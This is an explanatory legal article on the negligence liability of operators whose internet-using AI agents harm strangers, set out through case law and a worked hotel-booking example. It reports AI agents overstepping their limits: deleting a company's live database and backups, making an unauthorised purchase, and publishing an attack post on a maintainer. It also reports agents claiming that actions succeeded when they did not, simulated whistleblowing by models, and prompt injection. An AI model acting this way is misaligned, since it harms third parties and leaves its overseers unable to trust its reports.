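# Duties of care for AI agents that use the internet and act on a user's behalf

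## What is an AI agent with internet access, and how can it harm other people?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents with internet access can open websites, log in to accounts, send messages, change records and pay for things, usually for someone else. When an agent harms a person who never agreed to deal with it, the legal question is what the people behind the agent owed that person. In the United States and in England and Wales, much of the answer comes from negligence law, under which someone who fails to take reasonable care may have to compensate those harmed. Courts have barely begun to apply that law to agents. In the summer of 2026, Solicitors Journal, a magazine for English lawyers, reported that no decision appeared to address the issue directly.

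There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of lawyers, identifies three features that matter for liability: how far the system runs without human involvement between instruction and result, whether it plans its own steps, and whether it can act on other systems through tools. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does the planning, and ordinary software carries out the actions. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a briefing by an Australian law firm, distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which the model follows steps a programmer set in advance. For example, a system that looks up a reservation by a set routine is a workflow, while one told to sort out the June bookings is an agent if it chooses its own steps and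 tries another when one fails. An agent's operator cannot list in advance everything it will do.

### How a web agent works

A web agent runs in a cycle. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes one version for programmers who connect the company's Claude model to a browser. The operator's program first sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with requests, such as to open an address and read the page. The program carries these out in the browser and returns the result, often as a text list in which every link, button and box has a reference tag. The model uses that list to choose its next action, such as clicking the second item, and the program carries that out too. The cycle ends when the model replies with ordinary text instead of a request. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same cycle, in which the model looks at screenshots and the operator's program works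 the mouse and keyboard.

In this arrangement every action passes through software that the operator controls, so the operator can refuse a request, hold it until a person approves it, or log it. A model can request several actions in one turn, such as clicking, typing and pressing Enter. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* tells programmers who want human approval to check before each action, because a single batch can complete a multistep operation. It also warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. An agent can then report that it has cancelled a booking when it has not, or build further steps on a mistaken first one.

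Consumers seldom write such a program themselves and instead use a finished product. In the one described in Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, a browser opens in a side panel of a desktop app, and Claude navigates, reads and fills in forms. The developer has built the cycle, and the user mostly controls the task, the accounts and any approvals the product offers.

### What each added power puts at risk

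An agent that can only read and summarise public pages has few ways to harm other people. It can do more harm if it logs in to an account, because it can then see and change whatever the account holder can, and many business accounts hold other people's records. Anthropic warns that logging in raises the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection (text planted in a page that the agent mistakes for an instruction), and recommends using a dedicated account with few privileges when a task requires a login.

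In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of the software company PocketOS and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that PocketOS mainly serves car-rental companies and has since recovered the data. The database held the reservations of the rental companies' customers, who, unlike PocketOS, had not chosen to use the agent.

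Giving an agent a password often lets it spend money, even if nobody decided to allow that. In February 2025, Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler logged OpenAI's agent, Operator, in to his online grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. It spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such irreversible steps (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Fowler bore the loss himself, but an agent with a company's card and access to a supplier's portal can place or cancel orders at the expense of people who have never heard of it.

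An agent that is allowed to publish can damage someone's reputation. In February 2026 an agent running under the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's own account, reproduces a statement from the anonymous operator, who had told the agent to blog often and to answer comments without asking. The operator admitted to "min supervision" and to not reviewing the post before it went up, and left the agent running for six more days. Nobody has verified the statement. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. The operator had kept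 the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but not the maintainer.

OpenAI's advice to programmers is graded in the same way. An agent may log in to a site or upload a file if the user approved this at the start. It should ask again immediately before it deletes data, changes who has access to an account, sends or posts anything to an outsider, or confirms a payment. The user should take over for the last step of a password change.

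### Who is involved

The operator, often called the "deployer" in legal texts, is the person or organisation that runs the agent and gives it its tools, credentials and task. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. A third party is anyone harmed who has no contract with the operator covering the harm. Real supply chains are longer, and IMDA counts seven roles, including the firms that supply the browser tools and the platforms on which others build agents. One company can fill several of these roles.

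Who fills each role depends on the set-up. A consumer who runs a personal assistant is both user and operator, with little technical knowledge and little control over the product's design. The lawyers in IMDA's group preferred to treat such a person simply as a user, and noted that the EU's AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. A business that runs an agent for its staff or customers is the operator, and usually buys the model from a developer elsewhere. A laboratory that tests its own agents is both developer and operator, and may be testing because it does not yet know what the agent will do. Mallesons mentions a simulation in which Anthropic found that some of its models would occasionally try to send whistleblowing messages to regulators and the media. Nobody receives messages sent in a simulation, but if the agent had a live email account,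 the people named in them would be third parties.

### The kinds of harm

How the law classifies a harm affects whether a claim can succeed, however careless the operator was. Negligence law has traditionally dealt mainly with bodily injury and damage to physical property. Most agents act only on screens, so they seldom cause either directly, though Mallesons points to smart homes, humanoid robots and industrial maintenance as areas where models are starting to control physical things. Lost data is harder to classify. A court may find property damage if it regards a deleted database as property, but only financial loss if it regards the database as information.

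That second view would make the loss a pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or damage to their property. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic restrict negligence claims for such losses, and much of the harm a web agent can cause is of this kind. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, gives the example of earnings that a person never receives because an AI system made them lose a job opportunity.

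Other harms are covered by separate areas of law, which a claimant may use instead of negligence or alongside it. Privacy and data-protection law covers the exposure of personal information, and defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation. In the United States, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its California counterpart, the CDAFA, penalise unauthorised access to computer systems and allow civil suits.

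One incident can cause several of these harms. In a hypothetical case from IMDA's group, Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent needs details from a document she keeps with a cloud storage company, but the company's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into its servers. The intrusion causes further downtime and financial loss for the company and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers later lose money to identity theft.

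### The four parts of a negligence claim

A claimant in negligence generally has to prove four things. First, the defendant had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming the claimant, or people in the claimant's position. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Third, the breach caused the harm, so the claimant would have escaped it if the defendant had taken proper care. Fourth, the harm falls within the scope of the risk that made the conduct careless. For example, handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child drops the gun on a friend's foot and breaks a toe, the broken toe is outside that risk. English lawyers deal with much of this fourth requirement under the name "remoteness", and American lawyers under "proximate cause" or "scope of liability".

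A claim fails if any of the four elements is missing. For example, an operator that was reckless with its agent's permissions owes no damages to a stranger to whom it had no duty. An operator that did have a duty is still not liable for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented.

The fullest treatment so far for England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026). It is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which produces such statements on new technology. It deals with harms that nobody intended and does not bind any court. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the statement treats negligence as the main route to liability where no contract applies, and says there is no conceptual reason why negligence should not extend to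 AI.

In a contract claim, by contrast, the claimant must show that the other side broke a promise. A contract can settle in advance who pays when an agent goes wrong, but ordinarily only the parties can enforce it, a rule called privity. A stranger harmed by an agent therefore gets little help from the operator's contract with the developer.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Legislatures and courts have limited it to certain fields, such as defective products and unusually dangerous activities. An old English example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine.

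Regulation, by contrast, consists of rules that a public authority enforces, often before anyone is harmed. Under the EU's AI Act, as Solicitors Journal notes, the European Commission has since August 2026 been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine does not compensate the person who was harmed. A breach of regulations may still help a claimant to show that a defendant was careless, but it is not conclusive proof.

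### An example: the cancelled booking

Suppose a small travel agency runs an agent built on a commercial model. The agency gives it access to the office email, logins for hotel-booking portals and a payment card for deposits. A choir that had reserved ten rooms through the agency for a weekend in June writes to cancel. The agent logs in to a portal and opens the calendar of a small family-run hotel. The choir and a walking club, which booked directly with the hotel, each have ten rooms there that weekend. The agent cancels the walking club's rooms and emails the choir to say that its booking has been cancelled.

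Nobody at the agency told the agent to change the club's booking, and nobody reviewed the cancellation before it took effect. The portal's terms allow agencies to change only their own clients' bookings, but the software does not enforce this limit. A separate company runs the portal. The agency and the hotel each have a contract with that company, but no contract with each other that covers the club's rooms.

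The club's organiser discovers the cancellation a week later. By then the hotel has let four of the ten rooms to other guests, so the club has to move elsewhere. The hotel cannot fill the other six. The choir's rooms are still booked, and the deadline for cancelling them passes that same week.

| Who | What they lose | Contract with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Walking club | £1,200: ten replacement rooms for two nights, at £60 a night more than the club had agreed to pay | None |
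| Hotel | £1,440: six rooms empty for two nights at £120 a night | None covering the club's rooms |
| Choir | £2,400: the full price of ten rooms it had asked to cancel | Yes, as the agency's client |

The agent has injured nobody and damaged no physical property. The choir can bring a claim under its contract with the agency. The agent's act cost the club and the hotel only money. They did not choose the agent, and any claim they bring against the agency will have to rest mainly on negligence.

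## Can an operator say that the AI did it?

If the hotel complains about the cancelled rooms, the travel agency may reply that its AI agent cancelled them on its own. A Canadian tribunal and two German courts have rejected versions of this defence, and California has abolished it by statute. An operator will therefore usually have to answer for what its agent does. In a negligence claim, however, the hotel would still have to prove that the travel agency was careless.

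### Why nobody can sue the software

A court can give judgment only against a legal person, meaning one that can hold rights and owe duties in law. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own assets, sign contracts and pay damages. An AI agent has no such status in the United States or in England and Wales, and it owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UKJT statement, the taskforce concluded that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", so in its view a system's autonomy does not make it a possible defendant.

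The word "agent" is misleading here. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. A standard American account of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) sets out the four elements in section 1.01 of the Restatement: the principal agrees to the arrangement, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has control, and the agent agrees or performs the service.

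Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent, so a web agent does not qualify even if it seems to meet most of these conditions. Under the commentary on section 1.04, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. Courts often follow a Restatement but do not have to, and the Institute wrote this one long before language models could plan their own steps.

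A human agent who wrongs a stranger is personally liable, often alongside the principal, so the stranger may be able to sue either one. When software takes the human's place, the stranger can't sue the agent.

### The agent as the operator's tool

The simplest way to connect an agent's act to its operator is to treat the agent as a tool. The cancellation then counts as the travel agency's own act, as if someone there had clicked the button.

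The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a February 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him the airline did not allow this. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that he claimed $880, the difference between the two fares.

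Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* lists the five elements of negligent misrepresentation that the tribunal found: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it, and a resulting loss. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

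Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision gives little help to strangers, because Moffatt was a customer who had relied on a statement made to him. The choir in the booking example is in a similar position, since it is the agency's client and received a false email from the agency's own account. The hotel and the walking club are not the agency's customers, so the decision gives them little help.

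The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, examined the autonomy argument more closely on 12 May 2026. The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. The defendant was a cosmetic-treatment company whose website chatbot said that the company's two directors, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist.

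The company argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, that no human had decided on them, and that nobody could tell what had caused them. It added that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no such error. The court held that even if the chatbot worked autonomously, it was merely a technical means of talking to customers, and the company had enough control over it. As evidence of this control, the court noted that after the complaint the company had stopped the false answers by giving the chatbot a new instruction and adding a filter for the German word for "specialist".

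The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The decision was not final in June 2026, and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the German and Canadian decisions as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

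A second German ruling, issued by a Munich court on 28 May, concerned Google's AI summaries (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies complained about the summary shown when someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam". The summary said that the publisher was known for dubious practices, and it linked the two companies to unrelated firms. The first source it cited did not mention either company.

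Google replied that it only displayed other people's information, and that users know they should check AI answers. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also considered that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had no adequate remedy against anyone. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains.

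The court granted most of the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view under several laws, and also cites decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle, and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

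In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson criticised human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story".

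Zweifel-Keegan infers that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need detailed logs of who authorised a task and within what limits, but Ferguson announced no such rule. His remark is still notable because he has generally opposed applying consumer law to AI before anyone has shown harm. But it covers only the easiest case, in which the tool does what someone told it to do. It doesn't cover the travel agency's agent, which cancelled the walking club's rooms without being told to.

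English law may attribute statements to operators less readily than the German courts have. According to a summary by Slaughter and May, a London law firm, the UKJT thinks a business may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking for it, and that a court would probably treat a chatbot on the company's website that way. The UKJT also thinks that someone who passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A Munich court attributed Google's summaries to Google even though they carried the heading "overview with AI".

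For defamation, the UKJT asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. It considers this more likely if the person reviewed the text beforehand, or deliberately used the AI to publish to the public in the course of business. Awkwardly, this makes an operator who checks each post more clearly a publisher than one who checks nothing. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer on its blog, admitted not reviewing the post and does not seem to have been running a business. An English court would have to decide whether telling the agent to blog often was enough to authorise what it wrote.

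### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should likewise treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace them, and the people harmed would bear the loss.

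The UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI's own acts. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this doctrine makes one person liable for a legal wrong that another person has committed. Software is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so it has no liability for the operator to share. But the UKJT accepts that an employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI negligently. If a clerk at the travel agency carelessly gave the AI agent a password it should not have had, the agency could be liable for the clerk's mistake.

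The American rules lead to the same difficulty. Section 7.07 of the Restatement, which governs vicarious liability for employees, defines an employee as an agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done, even if, as Chang notes, the principal seldom does so. A program that cannot be an agent therefore cannot be an employee either.

If a clerk who owed the hotel a duty of care had negligently cancelled the club's rooms, the agency would be liable however well it had trained and supervised the clerk. When software makes the same mistake, the hotel has to show that a person or the agency itself was careless, and perhaps neither was. An operator can therefore reduce its risk of liability by replacing staff with agents, which is the incentive Schneier worries about.

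A court could close the gap by asking whether the cancellation would have been negligent if a person had done it. It would then need a standard of reasonable conduct for software. If the standard were a competent clerk, the operator would be liable for mistakes that no clerk would make, even if the agent made fewer mistakes overall. A standard based on other agents would excuse errors that the whole industry has failed to fix.

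### Choosing and supervising the agent

Section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The fault is the principal's, so the hotel would not have to show that the software did anything legally wrong. The section applies to software only by analogy, because software is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. It applies more directly to people and companies the operator engages as agents, such as a consultant who sets up and manages the system on the operator's behalf.

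Ordinary negligence law can apply to the same conduct without the analogy, because people who use tools may have to use them with care. Slaughter and May report that, in the UKJT's view, professionals could be negligent if they use AI inappropriately, choose an unsuitable model or fail to validate its output. The hotel could argue that the travel agency should not have let the agent cancel every booking it could see, or that someone should have reviewed the cancellation before it took effect. Negligence is the most promising claim for most strangers, if the operator owed them a duty of care.

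### Duties that an operator cannot hand over

Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, remain with the person who owes them even when someone else does the work. For example, an employer must provide a safe system of work for its staff, and a hospital must treat its patients safely. Either can give the task to a contractor but remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

The UKJT's final statement discusses these duties, which its consultation draft did not, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The UKJT concluded that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm the organisation had to protect against, even if the decision to use the AI was not negligent. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), this will apply to NHS Trusts, which run public hospitals in England.

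In these cases the law comes close to the result that the UKJT refuses to reach through vicarious liability, but the hospital is liable for breaching its own duty to the patient. A court can compare the treatment the patient received with the treatment the hospital owed, without asking whether the software was negligent.

Few strangers can rely on this kind of duty. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a pupil injured in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, the UK Supreme Court tied such duties mainly to vulnerable people who already have a relationship with the defendant, such as patients and schoolchildren. A patient harmed by a hospital's scheduling agent might fit that description. The walking club would not, because it had no dealings with the travel agency.

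### Mobley v. Workday: when a supplier is the agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American case, concerns whether a software company can be an agent of the employers that use its product, though it is easy to misread as a ruling that software itself can be an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform, and received only rejections. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Federal employment discrimination laws cover "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent because they handed it part of their hiring.

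In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that she also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the agent theory to proceed. In her reading, Workday's software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. She also saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating work to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one.

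Employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate, which makes it harder to argue that they control Workday. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual rejections. Many operators have similar powers over the AI agent products they buy, so a supplier that does part of an operator's work might also count as the operator's legal agent. An injured person might then be able to sue the supplier too, but that would not by itself release the operator from liability.

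The case is far from a final judgment. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge the agency question only job by job. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against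 anyone.

Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's rule is broader. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and a web agent easily meets it. Because the section covers anyone who "used" the AI, it can apply to consumers as well as businesses.

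The ban is narrow. Under subsection (c), set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. A defendant can also offer evidence about the comparative fault of others, which a court uses to divide responsibility among those who contributed to the harm. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. The analysis also restates California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Section 1714.46 does not replace that rule, create a new duty of care, or presume that an operator was careless.

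If the travel agency were in California, it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It could still try to show that reasonable care would not have prevented the cancellation, or that nobody could have foreseen it. It could also blame the portal company, whose software let one agency cancel another customer's booking.

Courts will find it hard to separate the banned argument from the permitted ones. An operator that wants to prove a mistake was unforeseeable will offer evidence that the agent behaved unpredictably. Under one workable reading, courts would admit that evidence to show what the operator could have expected when it set the agent up, but not to show that responsibility had passed to the software. Claimants have already invoked the section in suits against OpenAI, and those suits may lead to the first rulings on it.

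### Why attribution does not prove carelessness

An operator can accept that the agent's act counts as its own and still deny having been careless. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail was driving the car, but was not negligent. The UKJT's approach allows this argument. According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT would assess negligence over a chatbot's false statement by looking at the careless acts that permitted it, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than at the statement itself.

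Most of the cases in which the autonomy defence has failed do not resolve this objection, because the claims did not require fault. The Munich court said expressly that the kind of injunction it granted does not require fault. In Hamm, the company argued that a careful business would have had no reason to guard against those questions beforehand, and it still lost. Mobley's surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the screening disadvantaged protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

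*Moffatt* is the exception, because the tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". But the case was a small claim by a customer, and the finding gives other operators little guidance on how much testing or checking would have been enough.

Attributing an AI's act to a person also does not prove that the person had a guilty state of mind. Deceit requires a false statement made dishonestly or recklessly, so in the UKJT's view a person is not liable merely because their AI produced a falsehood. The person must have known enough about what the AI would represent and intended others to act on it, or have been reckless about its truth.

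Attribution narrows the dispute to what the people at the travel agency decided. They gave the agent a login that could cancel other customers' rooms, and they let the cancellation take effect without review. If they had instead limited the agent to their own clients' booking numbers and tested that limit, a hidden fault in the portal could still have led the agent to cancel the club's rooms. In that case, the cancellation might count as the agency's act, but the hotel's negligence claim could still fail.

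## Does the operator owe a duty of care to strangers?

An operator generally has to take reasonable care that its agent does not injure strangers or damage their belongings. It seldom has to take care not to cost them money, but most people harmed by a web agent lose money. The hotel and the walking club in the booking example could therefore lose their negligence claims before a court considers how careless the travel agency was.

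### How American courts decide

Many American courts follow the rule in section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's account of the law on accidental injury. Under that rule, a person "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care" when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, even to strangers. A court can make an exception for a whole class of cases if it names a principle or policy that justifies one, as many have done for hosts who serve alcohol to their guests. New York and some other states look more closely at whether the defendant owed a duty to the particular claimant.

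The Restatement defines physical harm as injury to the body or damage to land, buildings or tangible belongings. An agent that controls a warehouse robot or the locks of a smart home creates a risk of such harm, so by default its operator owes a duty to everyone the agent might hurt. The travel agency's agent could only change bookings, make payments and send emails, so the hotel cannot rely on Section 7 and needs some other basis for a duty.

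### How English courts decide

English courts reach a similar result for physical injury by following earlier cases. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor bought shares in a company, relying on audited accounts that overstated its profits. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the auditors owed the investor no duty. One judge listed three conditions for a duty: the harm was foreseeable, the parties had a close enough relationship ("proximity"), and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. For almost thirty years, many lawyers treated this list as a test for every negligence case.

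In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (Lord Reed, 2018), police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer in the street in 2008 had fallen on Elizabeth Robinson, a frail passer-by. The Court of Appeal applied the three *Caparo* conditions and found no duty. The Supreme Court allowed her appeal and held that it was a mistake to think a *Caparo* test applied to all negligence claims, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports. Goudkamp and Nolan's *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2023) describes this as a striking rejection of the search for a general formula. Courts now look for a precedent that covers the facts, and extend the law by analogy if they find none. Precedent had long covered careless acts that injure passers-by, so Robinson did not have to show that a duty would be fair.

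Where people already owe a duty, using AI rarely changes it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* cites the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty whether or not AI helps to read the scan. No English precedent deals with an agent that cancels a stranger's booking, so the hotel would have to argue from the nearest human case. A clerk who cancelled another customer's rooms by mistake would probably owe no duty to that customer or the hotel, because they lost only money. The hotel's main difficulty is therefore that its loss is purely financial, which has little to do with the software's autonomy.

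### Is launching an agent an act?

Courts are much more willing to find a duty not to harm people than a duty to protect them. English judges now prefer to describe this distinction as one between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit, as Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows explain in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A bystander who watches a stranger walk towards a hole in the road generally commits no legal wrong by staying silent.

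*Tindall* shows how hard the line can be to draw. A driver named Kendall skidded on black ice, crashed, and began flagging down other cars to warn them. He told the police call handler about the ice but not about his warnings, according to *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, a case note on the decision. The police arrived, and an ambulance took Kendall away. After the police left, another driver lost control on the same ice, and Malcolm Tindall died in the collision. His widow argued that the police had made matters worse by displacing Kendall, who had been warning other drivers. Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court found no duty. The police did not know about Kendall's warnings and had no reason to.

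An operator might use the same distinction to argue that starting the agent harmed nobody, and that the operator's only possible fault was failing to do something, such as restrict the login or read the cancellation. Courts have accepted arguments of this kind. In *Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009), a council tenant killed his neighbour after the council had threatened to evict him, and the House of Lords held that the council had no duty to warn the neighbour.

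The reply is that the operator chose the agent, gave it a login and a goal, and started it. The walking club had ten rooms before the agent ran and none afterwards, so the agent made matters worse. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UKJT statement, told the *Law Gazette* that in most real examples the cause of the harm is someone's use of AI, or sometimes their decision not to use it. In *Mitchell*, another person chose to kill, but here no other person intervened between the travel agency's actions and the cancellation of the rooms.

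The reply is more convincing in the ordinary case. In negligence law, a failure during an activity counts as part of the activity, so a driver who forgets to brake has driven carelessly. The UKJT also thinks that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places that remark in the discussion of causation, and the remark does not establish a duty to protect strangers from every kind of loss.

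The operator's argument is stronger when made by someone who had less to do with launching the agent. A consultant who notices a client's agent misbehaving and says nothing has probably only failed to help the people it harms. An operator that learns of a problem its own agent caused is in a weaker position, even if it launched the agent with care. Under section 39 of the Restatement, someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm. The section does not cover financial losses, so it would not oblige the travel agency to warn the club.

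An agent can also make matters worse by reassuring people. 39 Essex Chambers' *Tindall and Another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) lists several exceptions to the rule on omissions, and one is preventing someone else from guarding against a danger. The email telling the choir that its booking was cancelled similarly gave the choir a reason not to cancel the rooms itself before the deadline. The choir can rely on its contract, but after *Tindall* a stranger who received such an email would probably have to show that the operator knew or should have known what the message would stop them from doing.

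### When somebody else misuses the agent

Suppose a fraudster emails the travel agency a prompt injection, and the agent follows it and cancels the rooms. The immediate wrongdoer is now a person, and the law seldom makes one person responsible for another's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema that Littlewoods had bought to demolish, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods did not know that vandals had been getting in, and the House of Lords held that it was not liable.

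Lord Goff accepted that a defendant could be liable for creating a source of danger if it was foreseeable that others would interfere and set it off. His example was *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), in which a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them.

The UKJT thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis for releasing a system without suitable safeguards while knowing what harm it could do if misused. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares developers to knife manufacturers, who know that criminals misuse knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do far more damage. It also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker had sold a ship knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. The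 Court of Appeal allowed the claim against the shipbroker to continue, but held only that a duty of care was arguable.

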